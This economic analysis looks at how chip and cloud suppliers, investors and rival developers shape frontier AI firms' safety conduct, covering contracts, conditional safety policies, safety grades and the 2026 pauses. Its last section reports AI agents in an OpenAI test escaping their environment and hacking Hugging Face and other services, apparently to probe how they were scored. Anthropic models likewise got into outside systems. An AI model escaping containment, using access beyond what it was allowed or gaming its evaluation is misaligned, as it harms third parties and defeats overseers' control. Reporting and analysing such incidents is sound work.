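About 150 start-ups are working on AI chips, but the most serious entrants are Nvidia's own customers. Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), which Epoch AI estimates gave it more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025. It now also sells TPUs to other data-centre operators. Amazon's chief executive said in July 2026 that its chip business would have annual revenue of more than $25 billion if it were a separate company. By comparison, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in a single quarter.

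Chips that a company makes for its own use may not count as sales, so a 90 per cent share could overstate Nvidia's position. Its customers also have some bargaining power. Epoch AI notes that four or five of them account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and several can threaten to use more of their own chips.

When developers switch from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPUs, the accelerator market becomes less concentrated, as measured by the HHI, but those developers then depend on a direct competitor. Nvidia, by contrast, has no leading model. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to avoid choosing between the two suppliers by designing their own chips, though they would still need another company to manufacture them.

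### What the partnership contracts contain

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, began studying three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based partly on confidential documents. By then the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion, and the FTC noted that all three were also developing their own models.

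In return for their money, the investors received rights to some of the developers' equity and revenue, along with some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The FTC staff thought the deals might affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers. They also worried that developers would find it harder to switch suppliers and that the cloud companies could see sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. The study was about competition and consumers, not safety.

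Microsoft and OpenAI have changed their terms twice since then. In October 2025 Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI's reorganized business, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing power but kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. Those rights covered models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not define. In April 2026 the companies agreed that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider.

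Anthropic's contracts are now better known because it has published a prospectus for its stock market listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) gives these terms:

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested so far | About $18 billion | About $23 billion |
| Further investment promised, with conditions | Up to $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Economic stake | About 9%, plus 11% if it converts its notes into shares | At least 6.6% |
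| Limit on the stake, which the investor can waive | 12% | 14.99% |
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $110 billion through 2036 | $114.5 billion through 2033 |

Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft. In the prospectus, it calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they could favour their own models.

The cloud companies are also an increasingly important sales channel. Sales through them rose from 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48 per cent in the first half of 2026. Reuters calculated that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar customers paid through them in 2025, and their fees seem to have risen sharply since. Anthropic's revenue was a little under $5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, so sales through the cloud companies came to about $8 billion.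 Its fees to sales partners in that half were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. The increase equals about a third of the cloud sales, although some of it went to other partners.

### How suppliers could affect safety conduct

Suppliers affect developers' safety conduct most directly through *price and allocation*. Jensen and colleagues showed that cheaper computing power can make developers either safer or more dangerous. In a shortage, suppliers also decide whose orders to fill first, and Anthropic warns that its partners' conflicts of interest could "adversely affect our access to compute". A developer short of chips may take them from safety research, though that would be the developer's own decision. OpenAI promised a safety team 20 per cent of its computing power in 2023, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing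 power.

Contract terms affect which company loses money when an AI developer acts cautiously. Anthropic owes Google minimum payments even when the machines are idle, so Google loses little at first if Anthropic pauses its work, and has less reason to object.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic give them less control than their investments might suggest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that their shares are non-voting and that a special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. Investors can also have influence without formal votes. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Microsoft helped to determine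 who runs the company, but it did not overrule a safety decision, since a law firm's review later found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Britain's competition authority concluded in 2025 that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but did not control it.

*Withdrawal of access* is the strongest threat a supplier has. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 because Parler had not removed posts that encouraged violence. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military unit after reports that it had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. These customers brought in little money compared with a frontier developer. If Amazon cut off Anthropic, it would risk at least $110 billion in sales and the value of its stake in the company.

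### What suppliers have done

The clearest known case of a cloud company weakening a safety measure involves a joint board that Microsoft and OpenAI set up to review powerful models before release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said the board had approved them later.

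Microsoft was probably thinking more about its search engine than its sales of computing power. But it was OpenAI's main investor and only major cloud supplier at the time, so OpenAI would have found it hard to punish a breach of the rules.

There is no comparable public case of a chipmaker or cloud company refusing to supply a frontier developer until it improved its testing. Such demands could be confidential. Still, neither the FTC's summaries of its study nor the published accounts of Anthropic's prospectus mention one, although both describe the partners' commercial rights in some detail.

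### Why a supplier might not police safety

A supplier with a great deal of market power could impose safety rules without losing its customers. It would still need a reason to do so. Suppose a rule would prevent $\Delta H$ of expected harm but reduce a developer's purchases by $\Delta Q$. If the supplier earns a margin $m$ on its sales and would bear a share $\lambda_s$ of the harm, the rule pays for itself only when

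$$\lambda_s \, \Delta H > m \, \Delta Q$$

If the rule prevents $10 billion of expected harm and the supplier would bear 2 per cent of it, the supplier saves $200 million. But if the developer buys $2 billion less computing power as a result, and the supplier's margin is 36 per cent, roughly Google Cloud's, the supplier loses $720 million. The supplier is then $520 million worse off overall, even though the rule is well worth having for society. Competition between suppliers would make the supplier's position worse, because the developer could take its whole contract elsewhere and the harm might happen anyway.

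Bloomberg Opinion points out that the big cloud companies can profit whichever model a business uses. A scandal that moved customers from one developer to another might therefore cost the cloud companies very little, so $\lambda_s$ is likely to be small even for harms that customers notice.

Some safety work benefits suppliers. Testing and monitoring use a lot of computing power, so a cloud company gains when a developer does more of them. Its interests conflict with safety mainly when safety means that the developer trains less, releases later or refuses customers.

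Shares in the developer make a bigger difference. If Anthropic is worth the $2 trillion it hopes for, Amazon's 9 per cent is worth $180 billion, and a scandal that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost Amazon $18 billion. That gives Amazon a strong reason to want Anthropic to avoid scandals, but also a reason to want it to win the race, since falling behind could cost Amazon just as much. The stake gives Amazon the same mixed incentives as Anthropic's other shareholders, and it doesn't help victims who can't make Anthropic pay.

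Cloud companies also compete with the developers they supply. If Google told Anthropic to test a model for another month, an antitrust authority might reasonably suspect that it wanted to help its own Gemini models. A government could avoid this problem by setting the rules itself and requiring suppliers to enforce them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that the small number of chip suppliers makes computing power practical to regulate. If so, concentration makes rules easier to enforce, but the law still has to give suppliers a reason to enforce them.

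### Nvidia's investments and Hugging Face

Nvidia's stakes in other companies were worth $109.7 billion in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. Some of those companies are frontier developers that buy Nvidia's chips, so critics call such deals circular.

If Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares in a developer and the developer spends the money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia gets the shares in exchange for chips that cost about $2.5 billion to make. If nobody else wanted the chips, Nvidia has in effect bought the shares at a 75% discount. But if another customer would have paid full price for the chips, Nvidia has given up $10 billion of sales. During a shortage, such an investment is therefore mainly a choice about which developer gets the chips.

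In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, which Bologa (2026) gives as $150 million in *AI Antitrust*. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other companies' chips and cloud services, but critics fear that Nvidia could steer developers towards its own hardware.

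The purchase matters for safety because Hugging Face sets rules for uploads and can remove models. Removal works poorly once many people have copies, so the initial decision to host a dangerous model is important. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run open models, and it would bear little of the harm from misuse. A strict hosting policy could still benefit Nvidia if a scandal threatened the site's reputation or led governments to restrict open models.

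### Do shared investors soften rivalry?

Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have all agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary investors may soon hold stakes in rival AI companies too. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that most institutions would in effect own the big AI companies as a group. Economists call this common ownership, and some think it makes companies compete less, because shareholders who own two rivals gain nothing when one takes profit from the other.

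In Cournot's model, suppose each firm's managers value a dollar of the rival's profit at $w$ dollars of their own. With two firms, firm 1's margin becomes

$$\frac{P - MC_1}{P} = \frac{s_1 + w s_2}{\varepsilon}$$

If the firms are equal and the elasticity of demand is 2, the margin is 25 per cent when $w$ is 0, 37.5 per cent when $w$ is 0.5, and 50 per cent when $w$ is 1, the same as under monopoly. The ordinary HHI is 5,000 in all three cases. Economists therefore use a modified index that adds the effect of ownership. This index would be 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 respectively.

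José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu applied such an index to American airlines in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). The same large fund managers owned shares in most of the big airlines, but the overlap differed between routes because different airlines flew them. Using data from 2001 to 2014, Azar and his co-authors estimated that common ownership had raised fares by 3 to 7 per cent. They also studied BlackRock's purchase of a rival fund manager in 2009, which increased the overlap for reasons that had little to do with airlines. Again, they found higher fares on routes where the overlap had increased more.

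Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They found that the correlation between fares and the modified index, which combines ownership with market shares, came from the market shares. The index is therefore open to the same criticism as older regressions of prices on concentration. The correlation also depended on how researchers treated the shareholders of bankrupt airlines, who may have had no control. Another objection is that it isn't clear why an airline manager setting the fare from Denver to Dallas would think about BlackRock's other investments.

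If common ownership did soften rivalry between AI developers, it could make delays easier. Suppose a month's delay costs Anthropic $1 billion in profit, of which OpenAI gains $700 million. A fund that owns 5 per cent of Anthropic and no OpenAI shares loses $50 million, while a fund that owns 5 per cent of each loses $15 million. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, this corresponds to lower enmity. A fund that owns shares across the whole economy has a further reason to favour caution, because a large AI accident would also hurt its other holdings.

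The evidence from airlines is too disputed to assume that common investors soften competition between the companies they invest in, and the mechanism looks weaker for AI. Anthropic's founders can outvote its investors on ordinary matters. The largest common investors also have unequal stakes. Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI but agreed to put at most $5 billion into Anthropic, so it would still lose if customers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI's discounts don't look like a sign of softened competition either.

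### What happens when one supplier fails

Early on 20 October 2025, an error in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted thousands of websites and apps, including Snapchat, Signal and the AI search engine Perplexity. An automated program had applied an out-of-date list of network addresses for an important database. Another program then deleted the list because it was out of date, so software could not find the database. Amazon fixed this within about three hours, but the failure had spread to other services, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

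Critics of concentration often cite this outage, although Amazon has only about a quarter of the cloud market and its other regions kept running. Many customers had put everything in one region or unknowingly used another company's service that depended on it, and the HHI doesn't measure either kind of dependence.

Whether concentration makes failures worse also depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each cloud provider independently has a 1 per cent chance of a day-long failure each year. If one provider serves everyone, all customers lose service about once a century. With four equal providers, a quarter of customers lose service about once every 25 years. The average customer loses the same amount of time either way. Concentration is worse only if a failure that hits everyone does more than four times the harm of one that hits a quarter of them, for example because hospitals can no longer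 send patients to each other.

The same reasoning applies to security. If one cloud company stores several developers' models, a single break-in could expose all of them. But a large cloud company may have better security than a small one, and a government has fewer sites to inspect.

Anthropic has spread its risk across Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller suppliers. This protects it only partly, because moving work between providers is, in its words, "costly, time-consuming". TSMC makes the advanced chips for nearly all of them, and Anthropic says that it has at times been unable to meet demand. A long interruption in Taiwan would hold back every frontier developer at once, however many cloud providers each one used.

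### Competition inquiries in late 2026

The FTC's staff report did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and its influence has been uncertain since the change of administration. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) wrote that the new government's emphasis on AI leadership seemed to be changing the FTC's priorities. Anthropic still lists antitrust scrutiny of its ties to the cloud companies among its risks.

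By December 2026 the authorities were paying more attention to chips. Bologa reports that the Justice Department was asking whether the Hugging Face purchase would restrict access to an important way of distributing models or tie developers to Nvidia's hardware. The FTC was reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to other companies and has begun to compete with them in data-centre chips.

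European regulators were examining Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face neutral, and ten civil society organizations had asked for an investigation. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would not normally need EU approval because Hugging Face is too small. At least two of the companies in a merger must each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU. In 2024, the EU reviewed Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli start-up Run:ai even though it was also below that threshold. Nvidia challenged the review, and a European court was due to rule in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, regulators may find it harder to examine purchases of companies with little revenue but an important position in the industry.

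These inquiries are about prices, entry and customers' freedom to switch. A condition that Hugging Face must treat all chips equally would help AMD and Google compete with Nvidia, but it would not give the site's owner a new reason to reject a dangerous model. A badly drafted condition might discourage removals, because a competitor whose model was removed could complain of discrimination.

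## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Suppliers and competition authorities have asked little of AI developers on safety, so the developers themselves wrote most of the safety rules they follow. The largest developers publish these policies, so readers can compare the wording between companies and over time. Several companies now make their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

### OpenAI's clause

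OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds in each area, "High" and "Critical". A model has High biological capability if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model without strong safeguards. A model has Critical cyber capability if, for example, it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected systems from only a general instruction. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

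When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

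These conditions give OpenAI a lot of latitude. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an adjustment that made a $10 billion accident more likely could still pass. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions hold. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

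Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was going to replace the framework. The company was still using it on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: Astra's capabilities and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither reason involves a competitor, which fits the technology account better than the structure account.

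### Anthropic's conditional pledge

Anthropic used to make stronger safety commitments. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Under the original 2023 policy, it had to pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

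Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to doing alone. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and contains these commitments about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
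| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
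| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row follows from the other three, because Anthropic made no specific commitment for that case. The race models also predict the least care in that case. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety rises gradually with its lead, whereas Anthropic's promise either applies or doesn't.

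A delay also shrinks the lead that justifies it. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers a lead of two months or less insignificant. If its rivals keep working at the same speed, the promise covers at most four months of delay. Anthropic has not said how many months count as significant.

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model does not qualify merely because it could help novices make biological weapons, but Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its present safeguards for such models whatever its rivals do.

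Anthropic can also defend going ahead by arguing that competitors' models already create much of the danger. If it relies on this argument while risk across the industry is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve.

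### Safeguards that work only if everyone has them

There is a serious argument for tying safeguards to rivals' conduct. Suppose $N$ developers have equally capable models, and attackers will use any model that lacks safeguards. The safeguards then stop attacks only if every developer has them. Let $c$ be what they cost each developer, $b$ what each gains if the attacks stop, and $p$ the probability that any one rival keeps its safeguards, independently of the others. A developer that cares only about its own costs and gains will keep its safeguards if

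$$p^{N-1}\, b > c$$

If $b$ is $100 million and $c$ is $50 million, a developer with one rival needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that the rival will keep its safeguards. With two rivals, it needs to be more than 71 per cent confident in each, and with four, more than 84 per cent. In this case, more firms make safeguards harder to sustain. But the same firms could all keep their safeguards or all drop them, depending on what they expect of each other, as in the model by Fudenberg and Koh.

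Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could help firms reach the better outcome, because it gives them a reason to show that they are careful. But the promise is fragile, because it requires strong evidence about *all* competitors with highly capable models. If there is an 80 per cent chance of having such evidence about each competitor, the chance of having it about all of them is only 41 per cent when there are four.

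The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a developer's agents escape from a test environment, better containment at that developer would have helped, however careless its rivals were. OpenAI's clause, as announced, was not limited to misuse. But a rival's release of a model without safeguards against bioweapons would be a poor reason for OpenAI to weaken the monitoring of its own agents.

### Policies at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

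Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 presents some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. The company reasoned that these safeguards would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, takes rivals into account less explicitly. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If another company's model already makes the same attack possible, a new model may not uniquely enable it.

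Such a test can go wrong even if every company applies it honestly. Suppose a novice with the tools of 2021 has a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous pathogen. Ten developers then release models one after another, each raising the chance by one percentage point. Each release adds very little to what was available the day before, but the novice's chance is now 11 per cent. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biological threshold by comparing models with the tools of 2021. For its threshold on new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic similarly gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of the baseline. These thresholds therefore don't move when a rival releases something dangerous, although the companies' responses might change.

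xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 sets pass marks on particular tests. On a test of honesty, for example, a model passes if it gives dishonest answers less than half of the time. This mark doesn't depend on competitors, but it isn't demanding either.

### The companies' reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic says it changed its policy in response to a collective-action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed governments, which it said had started to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, according to City AM's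 *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

These reasons support the structure account, but companies have an interest in describing their choices as forced. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It changed its rule because it expected competitive pressure to make the rule harmful, before ever having to choose between pausing and falling behind.

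The pledge had also become much more expensive to keep. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $97 million a quarter in 2024, and will average about $13 billion a quarter in 2026 if the forecast of $53 billion for the year is right. A pause in new models would put far more money at risk than before, though it wouldn't cost a full quarter's revenue. Models were also getting closer to the capabilities that would trigger a pause. These two changes could have led Anthropic to drop the pledge even if the number of rivals had stayed the same.

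The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people had relied on Anthropic's promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance. If he is right, the change affects $p$ in the formula above, because a rival that trusts Anthropic less has less reason to keep its own safeguards.

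One defence of the change is that such commitments were always supposed to lead to regulation. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a supporter says his earlier writing on the commitments generally discussed "escape clauses" too. But the discussion also quotes an earlier description of the commitments as including a promise to delay development if necessary. Anthropic's policy had contained an escape clause since 2024, in a footnote that allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 therefore moved an existing exception to the centre of the policy.

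OpenAI's clause met similar objections. Fortune (2025) reported criticism from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, and others. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a more basic complaint, that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves unclear how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work. If the safeguard requirement is vague, OpenAI can interpret it generously and may never need the clause about rivals.

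### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute publishes a comparison of developers' safety practices twice a year. According to the summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the comparison is meant to counter competitive pressure by making safety practices visible, so that poor ones damage a company's reputation. A panel of technical and governance experts grades each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

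The table compares the July 2026 edition with the previous one, which Fortune (2025) described that December. The scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

| Company | Rank in late 2025 (of 8) | Rank in July 2026 (of 9) | Grade and score in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | C (2.28) |
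| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 6 | 4 | |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5 or 6 | |
| Alibaba | 8 | 5 or 6 | |
| xAI | 4 | 7 | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 8 | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | 9 | F |

The most useful comparison is between xAI and the top three. In November 2024 these four companies had the best models, with xAI slightly ahead of Anthropic. All four are American and compete for many of the same customers. If a developer's market position determined its safety conduct, their grades should be similar, but Anthropic's score is about four times xAI's. Similarly, Rumelt found that lasting differences in profits were larger within industries than between them.

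Meta's and xAI's grades also moved in opposite directions within about seven months, after both were in the D range in late 2025. A general increase in competition would not explain why one rose and the other fell, so decisions by their leaders or owners are a more likely reason. Alternatively, the companies' conduct may have changed less than their disclosures did. Only five of the eight companies in the earlier edition answered the institute's survey, and a company that begins to answer could raise its grade without making its models safer.

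The comparison with Chinese and European companies is less informative because they differ in more ways. Mistral is much smaller than Google, and DeepSeek is best known for open-weight models, which a developer can't monitor once people have downloaded them. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who sells models in the EU, so there is no strong reason to expect the European company to do best. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) nonetheless calls it "dissonance" that Europe has led on regulation while its top AI company came last.

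### How much depends on the grader

A total score depends on the weight of each area. OpenAI came first in risk assessment in July 2026, partly because it ran a broader set of tests, yet Anthropic was 0.38 points ahead overall. Suppose all six areas count equally and OpenAI's advantage in risk assessment was 0.3 points. Anthropic's average advantage in the other five areas would then be

$$\frac{6 \times 0.38 + 0.3}{5} \approx 0.52$$

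OpenAI would overtake Anthropic only if risk assessment counted for more than 63 per cent of the total. Moderate changes in the weights would therefore leave Anthropic first in this example, but they could easily reorder companies with closer scores.

Rankings also depend on what is graded. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only how companies manage risk, such as whether they set clear limits and say what they will do if they reach them. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and judged none of them better than "weak". Anthropic and OpenAI led both comparisons, so their position doesn't depend on one organization's method. But Meta was ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings and well behind it in the institute's index later that year.

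Graders also have views. The Future of Life Institute's president had publicly criticized OpenAI's clause about rivals. One of the six graded areas is existential safety, where every company got a D or an F in late 2025. Someone more worried about fraud or privacy than human extinction might rank the companies differently.

### Why several companies loosened their policies

The companies' grades differ widely, but some of their policies have changed in the same direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. All four also once banned military uses of their models but have since sought defence work. xAI and Mistral seek it too.

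When four companies with different leaders make similar changes, the changes probably have a common cause, but it need not be competition between the companies. All four faced an American government that had become less interested in safety rules. They also all learned that dangerous capabilities are hard to measure, which Anthropic gives as a reason for no longer specifying in advance exactly which safeguards future models will need.

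Companies also copy each other. OpenAI's framework credits Meta for some of the criteria it uses to choose which risks to track, and compares its safety reports to Anthropic's. If one respected company adds an exception for careless rivals, others may adopt it because it looks like normal practice. Anthropic added its footnote in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their own versions over the next six months.

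Even so, the companies responded differently to pressure. In the week that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it was resisting a Pentagon demand to loosen its limits on military use of its models. City AM reports that the company could have lost contracts and been officially labelled a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic evidently considered some of its rules more worth defending than others, and market structure doesn't explain that choice.

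### Competing for a reputation

Safety policies that depend on what rivals do can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" that works largely through hiring. When someone chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

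If he is right, competition for employees could make developers more careful while competition for customers makes them less careful, and one effect may be stronger than the other. Suppose a safety practice costs a developer $20 million in lost sales but helps it attract five researchers, each worth $5 million more to the company than they are paid. The developer gains $5 million overall. If its rivals adopt the practice too, the hiring advantage disappears, but a developer that abandoned the practice would lose researchers. A practice could spread this way even if no customer cared about it.

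Amodei believes that the approach works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that Anthropic's own safety standard is still far too low. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants them to. Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and nobody has measured how often these conversations changed a competitor's policy.

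### Policy and practice

A company can act more or less strictly than its published policy suggests. Anthropic has stated since April 2026 that it is free to pause in any circumstances, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A reader of the weakened pledge alone would have expected less caution.

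OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power it needs, a large expense that a reader of the 2025 framework could not have predicted. But the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies disbanding it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Outsiders usually can't check how many people carry out a framework, and that number can change while the framework stays the same.

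A policy that the company can rewrite is also a weak commitment in the game-theoretic sense. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Many changes were small or added checks, such as giving the Trust the power to demand an outside review. But a competitor deciding whether to be careful must consider Anthropic's policy next year as well as its current one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

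Laws make some of these promises harder to withdraw. GovAI points out that companies' voluntary frameworks became a basis for legislation in California, New York and the EU. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. If a law sets a minimum for every developer and an authority enforces it, the least careful rival has to improve. That raises $p$ in the formula above and removes part of the reason for clauses about rivals.

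## The pauses and delays of 2026

Anthropic's policy does not commit the company to delay when the race is close and a rival is careless, and OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival lacks them. Both companies still held back work several times in the second half of 2026 while competing for the same customers. Other developers also delayed or limited releases.

| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
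|---|---|---|---|
| By 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks |
| By mid-September | Meta | The launch of its Muse model | Unclear |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | Unclear |
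| Late September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| 30 September | Google | General access to Gemini 4 Argon | At least until late October |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that Nvidia later agreed to buy. OpenAI realized a week later that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to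 find out how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI said in its post of 18 August that it then checked each kind of work separately before restarting it. The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Smaller training runs and some work on the Astra model continued. OpenAI had decided on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

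OpenAI said the new security had come at "great cost" and delayed its research, but gave no total. Its 20 per cent estimate for monitoring applies only to the computing power that runs the monitored models, so if those models used 30 per cent of the company's computing power, monitoring them would take another 6 per cent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by SmarterX that he expected "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress".

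Rivals did not wait. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026). But OpenAI began rolling out Astra only about three weeks later, on 3 September.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that an error left a partner's test environment connected to the internet, and four Anthropic models got into outside computer systems. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. It suspended some tests and paused its riskier RL environments, but kept selling and releasing models. Fortune reported that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, before the attack on Hugging Face.

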